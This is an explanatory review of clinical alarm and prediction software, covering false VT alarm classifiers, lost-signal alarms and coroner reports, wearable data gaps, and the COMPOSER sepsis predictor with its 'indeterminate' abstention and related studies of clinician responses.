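The gap between the two 2026 scores is too small to rank the systems, because the test set has only 482 alarms and the 95% interval for Syed and Yasaei's score runs from 78.5 to 86.8. The right-hand columns are more useful, and show that the system with the highest score silences more genuine alarms than either version of Syed and Yasaei's. It still scores highest because it also removes more false alarms. Under the same formula, a program that silenced every alarm in this test set would score higher (33.5) than one that silenced none (28.4).

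*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.973, higher than the 0.961 of Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues and the 0.953 of Syed and Yasaei. But its recordings include the minute after the alarm, which a program deciding in real time wouldn't have.

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also compared missing signals with corrupted ones. Removing the light-based pulse signal lowered their system's score by 4.85 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 6.42. For blood pressure, the losses were 1.33 and 4.98 points. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that a signal quality check would be better used to remove a corrupted channel before the network processes it than to judge the reliability of its output afterwards.

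### Still untested at the bedside

All of these results come from replaying old recordings, and Syed and Yasaei state that nothing in their system is validated for bedside use. *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023) discusses a larger study in which Prasad and colleagues ran a new VT algorithm on data from 5,679 intensive-care admissions. The existing monitors had raised VT alarms in 30% of admissions, and the new algorithm did so in 14.3%. Its alerts were associated with a higher risk of death within 30 days, while the old alarms were not, which suggests that it was better at identifying dangerous episodes. This study was also retrospective, and Harvey notes that prospective ones are still needed.

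Published trials in which software silenced arrhythmia alarms for patients are hard to find. The nearest example is a study in a 10-bed cardiac surgery unit, *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (2012). The investigators programmed the bedside monitors with five "smart alarms" that combined several signals. One required ventricular tachycardia together with a rise in heart rate of 30 beats per minute and a 30% fall in blood pressure, both within 20 seconds. The ordinary alarms kept running, so a mistake by the new software could not leave a patient without a warning, but the study also could not show what staff would do if the false alarms stopped.

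The benefit may be smaller than the test results suggest. Of the 381,560 audible alarms in the San Francisco units in a month, 3,352 (0.9%) were false VT alarms. Removing every false alarm of the six types that Drew and colleagues judged would have cut the total by about 3%. VT and asystole alarms are among the most disruptive because they sound until somebody turns them off, so they may affect staff more than their number suggests. A trial would need to measure how quickly nurses respond to the remaining genuine alarms and how many patients are harmed after the software silences a genuine one.

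## Gaps in monitoring: detached sensors in hospital and unworn watches at home

Every alarm in the previous section came with a heart recording that a nurse or a program could examine. When an electrode falls off, there is no recording, so a better classifier can't help. The monitor can only report that it has lost the signal, and the patient's safety depends on who gets that message and whether they go to the bed. A watch left on a bathroom shelf creates a similar gap at home, usually for a harmless reason, but with no nurse on duty to check.

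### How a monitor reports a lost signal

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, separates technical alarms, such as those for a detached electrode or a flat battery, from physiological alarms, which concern the patient. The Johner Institute's *IEC 60601-1-8*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, gives cardiac arrest and low blood oxygen as examples of physiological alarms.

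Both kinds of alarm have a priority. The 2020 amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard (IEC, 2020) ties each priority to what staff should do. A high-priority alarm should make them interrupt their work, a medium-priority one should make them rearrange it, and a low-priority one is something to plan for later.

Manufacturers usually choose the alarm priority. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, from an annotated copy of the standard, advises them to consider mainly how severe the harm would be, and how quickly it would develop, if nobody corrected the problem. This harm is difficult to judge for a detached electrode because it depends on the patient. An hour without monitoring matters far more for someone whose heart keeps pausing than for someone about to go home. Some systems let the hospital change the priorities, but this helps only if somebody changes them for the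 right patients.

On a heart monitor, the technical message "Leads off" means that an electrode or its cable has lost contact. "Cannot analyse ECG" means that the software cannot label the heart rhythm, even though the electrodes may still be attached.

These messages often go to a central screen instead of the bedside. Some American hospitals employ monitor watchers, who look at the screens for many patients at once. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, cites a national survey in which 62% of respondents from such hospitals said the watchers sat away from the patients' unit, and 6% said they were in a separate building. A watcher in another building has to reach a nurse instead of walking over to look at the patient.

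An alarm message can also fail to reach staff. Under the 2020 amendment, a system that staff rely on for alarms must confirm each delivery, and a broken connection must trigger a separate technical alarm. One-way pagers can't confirm delivery, so they must carry a warning not to rely on them.

### When somebody silences the alarm and nobody goes

In England and Wales, coroners write public reports when an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths. One, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *John Follon*, concerns a patient on a cardiac care unit in November 2022. Follon's monitor had shown intermittent complete heart block, in which signals from the heart's upper chambers don't reach the lower ones, and doctors were waiting to decide whether he needed a pacemaker.

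At 06:57 a lead came off and an alarm sounded at the nurses' station. A staff member acknowledged and silenced it at 07:04, apparently without checking on Follon. He last spoke to someone at about 07:30. At 08:45 staff found him in cardiac arrest, and he died at 09:06. The coroner could not establish when or why his heart had stopped, because the monitor had recorded nothing since the lead came off.

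The equipment detected the fault and a person responded within seven minutes, but the lead stayed off for the next 101 minutes. This was a deferral, in the sense used earlier, in which the person did not take over.

A second report, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Melanie Walker*, describes a design that makes this more likely. On the monitors at Royal Bolton Hospital, the leads-off alert did not return once staff pressed "acknowledge", even if the lead was still disconnected. The coroner was concerned that somebody might press the button because of an abnormal reading and miss a detached lead. Philips, the manufacturer, was planning to reconfigure its monitors so that the alert for a removed lead would sound again. The coroner warned that other hospitals faced the same risk until then. Royal Bolton also planned extra support for patients who pull off their equipment, such as a healthcare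 assistant who stays with them.

The standard allows an acknowledged alarm to stay silent either until the problem ends or for a set time. Only the timed version would have sounded again for Follon. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance* recommends that alarm signals show both that a problem has begun and that it is continuing, but a message left on a screen does this only for someone looking at it.

The 2020 amendment also defines a separate response, "responsibility accepted", for a nurse who agrees to deal with the problem. If the nurse declines, the system can send the alarm to a colleague. This improves on a button that only stops the noise, but a nurse can accept an alarm and then get called to another bed. The signal's return is better evidence that somebody has fixed the lead, so a leads-off alarm should keep recurring until the signal is back.

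### Ten minutes a day without monitoring

Repeated alarms would add noise on wards where staff already suffer from alarm fatigue, and how much they would add depends on how often signals drop out and for how long. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based … ECG monitoring system* (Thomas, Linnér and Dardashti, 2025) provides some of the best figures. It covers 49 patients in Lund, Sweden, who were monitored for a total of 998 hours after heart surgery. Each patient wore two systems at once, the hospital's usual five-cable Philips monitor and a new system with three wireless patches.

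The cabled system lost an average of 584 seconds of monitoring per day, or nearly ten minutes, and the patches lost 114 seconds. The team also counted each type of technical alarm, separating those that ended within 30 seconds from the rest:

| Technical alarm | Cables, longer | Cables, under 30 s | Patches, longer | Patches, under 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads off | 36 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| No signal | 25 | 172 | 8 | 170 |
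| Battery empty | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery needs replacing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot analyse ECG | 2 | 118 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 104 | 301 | 27 | 176 |

The patches do better partly because each one records its own ECG. If one or two come loose, the system falls back on the rest and raises a lower-priority alert. The cabled system stops monitoring if it loses its reference electrode. Much of the remaining difference comes from batteries, which caused 41 of the 104 longer alarms on the cabled system. A hospital could probably prevent many of those by changing batteries on a schedule, without buying new sensors.

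The "cannot analyse" counts are harder to interpret. Among longer alarms, the patches had 18 and the cabled system had 2, but the cabled system had 120 when short ones are included. That figure may be too low, because the cabled system does not store "cannot analyse" messages in its alarm history. An investigator had to find them by searching for stretches with no rhythm label and no other technical alarm. Many came just before a leads-off alarm, so they might warn staff that an electrode is working loose, but a hospital can't check this if its monitors don't store them.

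Based on these counts, wards could probably tolerate a repeating alarm. The cabled system produced 405 technical alarms in about 42 patient-days, or nearly ten per patient per day. Suppose it waited 30 seconds before sounding, then repeated the alarm every two minutes until the signal returned. Each patient would have about 2.5 first alarms per day and at most five repeats, since the average loss is only 584 seconds. That is fewer sounds than if every event sounded once. A 30-second wait is too long for a suspected cardiac arrest, but it is short compared with the 108 minutes between Follon's lead coming off and staff finding him.

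These averages are little help in judging gaps as long as Follon's, because the team replaced values more than three standard deviations from the mean with the mean interruption time before comparing the systems. The outliers here are the dangerous cases, although replacing them is a common way to stop a few values from dominating a result.

The patches also raised 364 correct high-priority heart alarms and 1 false one, while the cables raised 12 correct and 8 false. All but three of the patches' correct alarms were for an extremely fast heart rate, so prolonged episodes in a few patients could account for much of the difference. The physician who judged the alarms knew which system each came from. Novosense, which makes the patches, sponsored the study and helped plan it, although the hospital led it and an outside company analysed the data.

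### Deciding that nobody was wearing the watch

Losing only ten minutes of data a day would be an excellent result for a consumer watch. *VCR* (Weng, Luo and Shao, 2026) cites a three-month study in which Fitbit users had valid heart-rate data on 80% of days, Apple Watch users on 49% and Samsung users on 31%.

Researchers who use such data first have to work out when people were wearing the device. Apple's HealthKit, which stores health data on iPhones, does not record gaps explicitly, so a run of zeros can mean that somebody sat still or that the watch was in a drawer. Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, released phone and watch data from 11,894 people and published their rules for cleaning it:

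1. Mark the device as unworn during any stretch of more than 30 minutes in which all seven continuous measurements, such as steps and heart rate, are zero or missing.
2. Discard any day with more than 12 unworn hours.
3. Discard days on which the readings are above zero but barely change, which suggests a fault.
4. On the remaining days, treat a heart rate of zero as missing. If steps, distance or energy use is zero all day, treat that measurement as missing too.

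The 12-hour rule alone removed 59% of the 2.8 million days. After all the filters, 40% of the days remained, from half of the participants.

The rules are sensible for research on long-term health, but some would be dangerous in an alarm. A heart rate of zero almost always means that the watch lost contact, but a watch that calls for help after a lost pulse must be designed to allow for the possibility that the wearer has no pulse. An earlier cleaning step deletes heart rates below 40 or above 200 beats per minute as implausible. Intensive care monitors report a rate below 40 as extreme bradycardia, so a real emergency could appear in the cleaned data as a gap. The 30-minute rule can also discard a day as unworn when someone who has only a phone is ill in bed and hardly walks.

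A stricter wear rule also changes who is in the data:

| Minimum wear per day | People kept | Mean age | Cardiovascular disease | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,894 | 44.4 | 10.9% | 25.9% |
| 6 hours | 9,661 | 44.6 | 10.9% | 26.2% |
| 12 hours | 6,031 | 44.8 | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| 18 hours | 2,920 | 46.1 | 14.1% | 29.4% |

Schuetz and colleagues chose a 12-hour threshold as a compromise between data quality and keeping a representative group, and the differences at that threshold are small. At 18 hours, the group is noticeably older and sicker. A developer who tested a product only on such well-recorded days would measure its accuracy on unusually diligent wearers.

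### Models that work with missing nights and missing sensors

Some recent models accept incomplete data instead of requiring full days. *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on week-long pulse and movement recordings, divided into five-minute blocks, with a marker in place of any missing block. The team predicted 58 characteristics from each person's recordings, including health conditions, habits and medications. The average AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for alarm classifiers, was 0.767 with the whole week, 0.761 with weekends only and 0.742 with only the hours from midnight to 6 a.m.

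The small losses are impressive, but the test was favourable. The team removed data at set times, so the gaps were unrelated to how anyone felt. Characteristics such as obesity also persist all week, so Tuesday's data can make up for a missing Wednesday, but it can't show whether someone's heart rhythm became dangerous on Wednesday night.

Losing a whole sensor can be more serious. Weng and colleagues trained a model on four wrist signals (pulse, movement, skin conductance and temperature) and then removed them one at a time. Without the pulse sensor, the model's score for recognising emotions was about the same, 0.73 compared with 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Without the movement sensor, its score for recognising activities fell from about 0.76 to 0.42. Although this was better than the best competing model, which scored 0.38, a product should probably stop reporting activities at that point.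 Whether a device should abstain therefore depends on which sensor is missing and what the device is trying to detect.

### When people change how they wear a device

A gap in home monitoring data may itself be evidence about the wearer. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) examines adolescents and young adults with cancer, whose wearing habits varied by time of day and from person to person. For example, some people may wear a tracker mainly to exercise, so an unworn afternoon means something different for them than for someone who takes it off only to shower.

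In *Wearable Missingness as a Behavioral Signal*, Luan, Hershkovich and colleagues used Fitbit data from 390 people who had made 756 emergency visits for cardiovascular problems. Their program learned when each person usually wore the device on different types of day, then flagged departures from that pattern. These departures were 1.45 times as common as at baseline in the week before a visit, and 2.00 times as common in the week after. The total amount of missing data did not change significantly, so a count of unworn hours would have missed the effect.

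This is reasonable evidence that people's routines change around a cardiovascular emergency, but the reason is less clear. People who feel unwell may sleep at odd hours or forget to charge the device, and after the visit they may be in a hospital bed without it. To show that the change is specific to heart trouble, researchers would need to compare it with the effects of travel, a new job or a hospital visit for something else.

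The change is also too weak to justify an alert. Suppose a person has a 0.5% chance of a cardiovascular emergency in the coming week. If an unusual wear pattern is 1.45 times as common before an emergency, seeing it raises that chance to about 0.7%. In the earlier example, the monitor should ask somebody to check only when the risk is above 1%, so the pattern would prompt a new check only for people whose risk was already between about 0.7% and 1%. The stronger ratio of 2.00 applies to the period after the visit, when it is too late to warn anyone.

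Asking the wearer to put the watch back on takes much less effort than a nurse's visit, so a lower threshold for sending that message could make sense. The wearer is also the right person to ask first, because they usually know why the watch is off. If they do not reply, the device needs a second contact whom the wearer has agreed to in advance, or the request ends the same way as Follon's alarm.

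### Filling the gap or leaving it visible

Software can estimate missing values from the readings around them, which statisticians call imputation. The main argument for imputation is that researchers otherwise discard a lot of data, which in OpenMHC meant most of the days and half of the people. Schuetz and colleagues point out that any model for wearable data must either tolerate gaps or recover the missing values. Short gaps are often easy to fill because the body changes slowly. Cao and colleagues therefore hid long stretches of data when training their model, since it could have filled in short ones from the neighbouring blocks without learning much.

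Ignoring a gap can also distort the data. When Schuetz and colleagues convert minutes to hours, they add up the recorded steps and average the recorded heart rates. An hour in which the watch was off for 50 minutes then looks like an hour with very few steps, and its heart rate may come from only ten minutes of data. Explicitly estimating the missing values might be more accurate.

The argument against filling in missing signals is that the remaining signals lack some of the information. Weng and colleagues found activity recordings with similar movement, skin conductance and temperature but clearly different pulse waves, so no method could reliably reconstruct the pulse from the other three. A model trained to do so learns to produce plausible details with no basis, which they call "hallucination-like completion". During training, their model reconstructs only what a missing signal shares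 with the others, and it reconstructs nothing when two or more sensors are missing.

Filling gaps with estimates causes a worse problem in a live monitor, because it can hide the need to check on a patient. An estimate of Follon's heart rate based on the minutes before 06:57 would have shown a beating heart all morning and hidden the gap, which was the only sign that somebody needed to go and look.

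Developers can use incomplete data without hiding the gaps. The model in *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), built on data from Apple's heart and movement study, receives 27 measurements for each hour of the week, along with 27 flags that show which are missing. Google's *LSM-2* learns from incomplete recordings without first filling the gaps. A weekly activity summary can include estimated values if it labels them, but an alarm system should never treat an estimate as evidence that the patient is well.

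### What a log entry should record

A record of each gap lets a hospital find out afterwards what went wrong. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation lists several uses for alarm logs in AAMI's *Guidance for logging of alarm system data* (2017), including investigating harm to patients, identifying how equipment fails and checking whether staff followed policy. For a lost signal, five items cover most of what an investigator would need:

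| Item | What to record | In Follon's case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the signal stopped | 06:57 |
| Duration | When it returned, if it did | Never returned |
| Cause | Detached lead, flat battery, lost connection, unreadable signal or unknown | Detached lead |
| Last good value | The last reliable reading and its time | Heart rhythm just before 06:57 |
| Who was notified | Who received the alarm, when they responded and what they did | A staff member silenced it at 07:04, apparently without checking on him |

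The last good value before a gap helps staff during the gap and investigators later. If the signal disappears after an hour of normal rhythm, an electrode has probably come loose, but if it disappears while the heart rate is falling, staff need to reach the patient immediately. Different causes need different remedies, and the Biobeat investigators described earlier could not tell which remedy they needed.

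Under the standard's 2020 amendment, an alarm log is optional. If a monitor has one for bedside staff, it must record the type and time of every high- and medium-priority alarm. The amendment only recommends logging low-priority alarms, the time each problem ended, the data behind the alarm and the staff's responses. A monitor therefore does not have to log "cannot analyse ECG" if the manufacturer gives that alarm a low priority.

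A watch needs a similar record, though the cause of a gap will more often be unknown. Schuetz and colleagues had to use half-hour runs of zeros to infer when a watch left the wrist or went on its charger, because HealthKit does not store those times.

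## A sepsis predictor that can answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about one in three hospital deaths, and treatment works better the earlier it starts, so hospitals want a warning before doctors suspect anything. Software that predicts sepsis relies on blood tests and nursing observations that may be many hours old, whereas a heart monitor has a continuous signal that it loses when an electrode falls off.

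*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a predictor built at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, COMPOSER uses a patient's record to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within the next two days. If the record differs too much from those used to develop the model, COMPOSER labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

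### From patient record to risk score

COMPOSER uses 34 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count, and six background facts, such as age and length of stay. When a measurement has no new value, the software carries the last one forward.

The first stage reduces the influence of old values. It converts each measurement to a standard scale, on which zero is the average, and multiplies it by a weight:

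weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since staff took the measurement, and α is a number the model learns for each variable. A new reading has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.76 after 12 hours, 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days. Since zero means average, the model treats a reading as closer to average as it ages, so yesterday's worrying blood test looks less worrying today even if the patient has not improved.

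The designers also kept the network from directly using how often staff test each patient. Frequent testing is evidence that staff are worried, as with the albumin results described earlier, but testing habits differ between hospitals. The designers gave up some of this evidence so that the network would work in more hospitals.

A small neural network then compresses the weighted values into 40 numbers. The second stage compares these with two sets of trusted examples, one of hours from patients with sepsis and the other of hours from patients without it. The team limited how much data could be missing from an example and how large the model's error on it could be, choosing limits that favoured catching sepsis over avoiding false alerts.

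The comparison uses conformal prediction, the statistical method that flagged ambiguous pulse recordings in an earlier example. Here it tests whether a case is familiar:

1. Add the new case to one of the trusted sets.
2. Measure how similar each case in the set is to every other, using the angle between their lists of 40 numbers.
3. Add up each case's similarities and reverse the sign, so that the strangest cases have the highest scores.
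4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of trusted examples that are at least as strange as the new case.
5. Do the same with the other set.
6. If either p-value is above 0.05, pass the case on for a risk score. Otherwise, label it indeterminate.

Suppose each set contains 200 examples. Three invented patients might give these results:

| Patient | Septic examples at least as strange | p-value | Non-septic examples at least as strange | p-value | Result |
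|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.03 | 48 | 0.24 | Risk score |
| B | 70 | 0.35 | 30 | 0.15 | Risk score |
| C | 8 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.01 | Indeterminate |

Patient B resembles both sets, so it may be hard to tell whether B is developing sepsis, but B still gets a score. In the terms of Hendrickx and colleagues' survey, COMPOSER rejects novel cases but scores ambiguous ones. The third stage, another small network, turns the 40 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. COMPOSER alerts when the score passes a threshold, which the team set to detect 80% of septic hours in the training data.

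With a cutoff of 0.05, COMPOSER would reject about 5% of ordinary hours if its trusted examples were a random sample of them. It rejects far more, presumably because the team had excluded examples with a lot of missing data. The cutoff doesn't limit how often the scores are wrong, unlike the 5% budget in Learn-then-Test, which limits one kind of error.

### How often COMPOSER gave no answer

The team trained and tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients at UCSD and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The share of hours that it labelled indeterminate varied between groups of patients:

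| Unit | Non-septic hours | Septic hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

An indeterminate answer is therefore mildly reassuring, because it is about half as common in septic hours as in other hours. If 3% of intensive-care hours are septic, an indeterminate answer lowers the chance of sepsis to about 1.5%. With the penalties in the earlier example, that is still above the 1% at which somebody should check the patient. The one-half ratio depends partly on how the team chose its trusted examples, so a hospital that chose differently would need to measure it again.

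COMPOSER rejected every septic hour for a few patients with sepsis, so it could never have warned anyone about them. The median share of such patients across the patient groups was 1.1% of those with sepsis. Emory's intensive care records included 7,913 patients with sepsis, and 1.1% of those would be about 87 people.

Abstention caused only a minority of the missed cases, though. COMPOSER never alerted for 4% to 10% of septic patients, depending on the group, so most of these patients had scored too low to trigger an alert. The 1.1% figure also leaves out patients whose alert came late because COMPOSER had rejected the first few hours.

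### What reduced the false alerts

Shashikumar and colleagues report that labelling unfamiliar cases as indeterminate cut false alerts by 77–85% compared with baseline models. In Emory's intensive care units, the rate fell from 0.296 to 0.043 false alerts per patient-hour. In a 20-bed unit, that means just under one false alert an hour instead of about six.

However, the baseline in this comparison was an ordinary two-layer network that used the same measurements but lacked both the conformal check and the weights that reduce the influence of old values. Comparing COMPOSER with and without the check would isolate the effect of abstaining.

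The published figures do not show what share of the baseline's false alerts abstaining would remove. The baseline raised false alerts in 33% of non-septic hours in Emory's intensive care units, and COMPOSER withheld an answer in roughly 26% of such hours. Abstaining would remove about a quarter of the baseline's false alerts if the withheld hours were a random selection, and almost 80% if every one of them would have produced a false alert.

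COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alerts than the baseline, but the share of alerts that were true hardly changed, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the baseline. These two measures must count alerts differently. Otherwise, the baseline would have raised about six times as many true alerts as COMPOSER, which is impossible because COMPOSER already detected 79% of septic hours. The 85% reduction therefore doesn't mean that a nurse would find each alert more believable.

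A comparison with Epic's sepsis alert, an existing product from the company that makes UCSD's records software, is more useful to a hospital. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.029 false alerts per patient-hour and Epic's product raised 0.132. In the emergency department, the rates were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.050. COMPOSER's main advantage there was that its alerts came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

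Some false alerts may also have been useful, because about half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as an infection without organ damage or a need for mechanical ventilation.

### Fewer deaths in two emergency departments

UCSD began using COMPOSER in its two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 sepsis patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the 23 months before.

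When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses each received an average of 1.65 alerts a month and chose to notify a doctor in just over half of cases.

After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to monthly data from before the launch predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, so the relative reduction was 17%, or 22 fewer deaths. The model accounted for season, patient numbers, age, COVID-19 and how ill patients were.

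The result depends heavily on that prediction. The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points are a predicted rise that did not happen. Some rise is plausible, because the five months included winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But a fall of 0.8 points among 1,152 patients could easily be due to chance.

All of UCSD's emergency departments used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Staff had also received training and feedback, which may have made them more alert to sepsis independently of the software. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The investigators did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

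Some evidence supports a real effect. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with the 48.4% the model had predicted, and this could plausibly save lives. But it would take a randomised trial to show that the software caused the fall in deaths, because a before-and-after study can show only that deaths fell when the software arrived. Boussina and colleagues cite one randomised trial of a different sepsis algorithm, which found fewer deaths but had only 142 patients.

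The study also provides little information about abstention. The alert appeared only when a score was above the threshold, so a low score looked the same to nurses as an indeterminate case, in which COMPOSER had abstained.

Sepsis prediction has moved closer to routine use in the United States. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared another predictor, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University. In an earlier study of that system, also not randomised, fewer patients died when a clinician had confirmed the alert.

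### A second look at borderline scores

COMPOSER's conformal check doesn't catch ambiguous cases like Patient B. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a second step for them. It uses a language model to read the notes that doctors write about a patient, which the original COMPOSER ignores. The new system works as follows:

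1. If the risk score is above 0.75, alert immediately. If it is below 0.5, do nothing.
2. If the score is in between, have the language model search the notes for signs and symptoms such as fever, confusion or low urine output.
3. Use those signs to rank 19 possible conditions by likelihood. One is severe sepsis, and the other 18 can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
4. Alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspected bacterial infection.

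The team ran the system on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 without showing its alerts to staff. It detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as COMPOSER alone, but gave about three quarters fewer false alerts, which raised the share of alerts that were true from 25.1% to 58.2%.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring rules were lenient. For a patient with sepsis, the team counted an alert as correct if severe sepsis was in the top five. For a patient without sepsis, it counted an alert as false only if severe sepsis came first. An alert that ranked severe sepsis third for a patient without sepsis was therefore not counted as false.

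The 70.8% also covers only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once. A patient with sepsis whose score stayed low all day would not get a second look or count as a miss in this test.

When the team simply asked the language model whether a patient had sepsis, it detected only 34.4% of cases in an earlier group of patients, compared with 72.1% with the ranking step. The team used Mixtral 8x7B, which is far weaker than current models, so the direct approach might do better today.

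Cases that fail the conformal check still don't get a second review. They might benefit from one more than the borderline cases do, since a patient with few recent blood tests may still have a doctor's note that describes fever and confusion.

### When refusing on confidence fails

The 2025 system selects cases for a second look when their scores are close to the alert threshold. Many other systems similarly withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this approach on intensive-care data and found that it can make the remaining answers worse.

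They trained models to detect 25 conditions from patients' records and chest X-rays, then withheld more and more of the least confident answers. The main model's average AUC (the ranking measure used earlier) was 0.739 when it answered every case, but only 0.705 when averaged over the different levels of withholding.

The problem was worst for conditions where the model was confidently wrong about patients who had them. Overall, the model's confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of only about 2 percentage points, but the gap was 49 points for patients who had the condition in question and 9 for those who did not.

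A large gap like this is partly unavoidable when a condition is rare. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The model gives 40 patients a probability of about 50%, and 20 of them have it. It gives the other 960 a probability of about 5%, and 50 of them have it. These probabilities are accurate, yet for each of those 50 patients the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 95%.

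The model is least confident about the group of 40, so it withholds those answers first. It then answers "no" for everyone else, which is right 95% of the time but detects no cases. Half of the 40 have the condition, so withholding an answer is still useful if a doctor examines them. If no doctor does, the model has excluded the patients most likely to have the condition.

A standard correction that rescales all the probabilities together did not change the average AUC under refusal, probably because it leaves the order of confidence unchanged. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised that average to 0.764 for the main model. But across all the models tested, the gains were rarely statistically significant for individual conditions.

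COMPOSER avoids part of this problem because it tests whether a case is familiar rather than how confident the score is. It also compares each case with a separate set of septic examples, so it doesn't reject septic cases merely because they are rare. The 2025 version is more vulnerable to the problem because a patient with a confidently low score never reaches the language model.

Refusing low-confidence cases can still improve accuracy on hospital data. Doku also tested this approach on 10,000 hospital stays, where the task was to assign each patient to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy was 35% when the system answered every case, 64% on the most confident 23% of cases and 93% on the most confident 3%. The confidence scores ranked cases well, but the system had to refuse almost every case to become reliable.

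*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Mehrtens and colleagues showing that conformal guarantees are weaker than they appear when patients or hospital practices change. COMPOSER's developers suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases every week or month, so that a change in that share can prompt the hospital to update the model.

### What staff should do with "indeterminate"

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. If a nurse checked every indeterminate patient, a 20-bed unit would need about five checks an hour, because COMPOSER labels about a quarter of intensive-care hours indeterminate. Together with COMPOSER's remaining false alerts, these checks would interrupt staff about as often as the baseline model's six false alerts an hour.

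The hospital could reduce this by asking once per patient instead of once per hour. The developers also suggest sorting indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and whether the hidden score is high or low. Staff could then order a missing blood test for one patient and examine another.

Another option is to show the doubtful score with a warning, but this risks automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

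COMPOSER's developers argue that even a simple flag on unusual cases is likely to help people correct a model's mistakes. They cite *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in which 800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model greatly overestimated the prices of two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms gave estimates further from the model's inflated price than those who didn't.

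This is weak support for a bare "indeterminate" label, because the participants could still see the model's prediction and read exactly what was unusual. COMPOSER hides the score, and the label alone doesn't explain what is wrong.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a design closer to COMPOSER's. They asked 198 people to look for animals in wildlife photographs that were too difficult for a model. People were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the model, and 61.9% when told that the model had deferred to them. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

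Showing the model's guess made people less accurate on average. When the guess was wrong and came without a warning, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, compared with about 51% on the same kind of picture under the other conditions. For these photographs, hiding the guess and telling people that the model had deferred worked best.

Doctors and nurses may react differently. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI gave a separate prediction for each illness. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the AI replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that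 it deferred to the clinician.

The table shows the results for the illnesses on which the AI deferred or would have done so:

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed than when they worked without AI, 11 more out of every 100. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but some may still have taken it to mean that the illness was absent. They may also have focused on the illnesses for which the AI gave a prediction.

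The experiment was limited because it was an online survey and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors. COMPOSER also gives a single score, so clinicians using it would have no other predictions to distract them. The result is still a serious concern for sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal.

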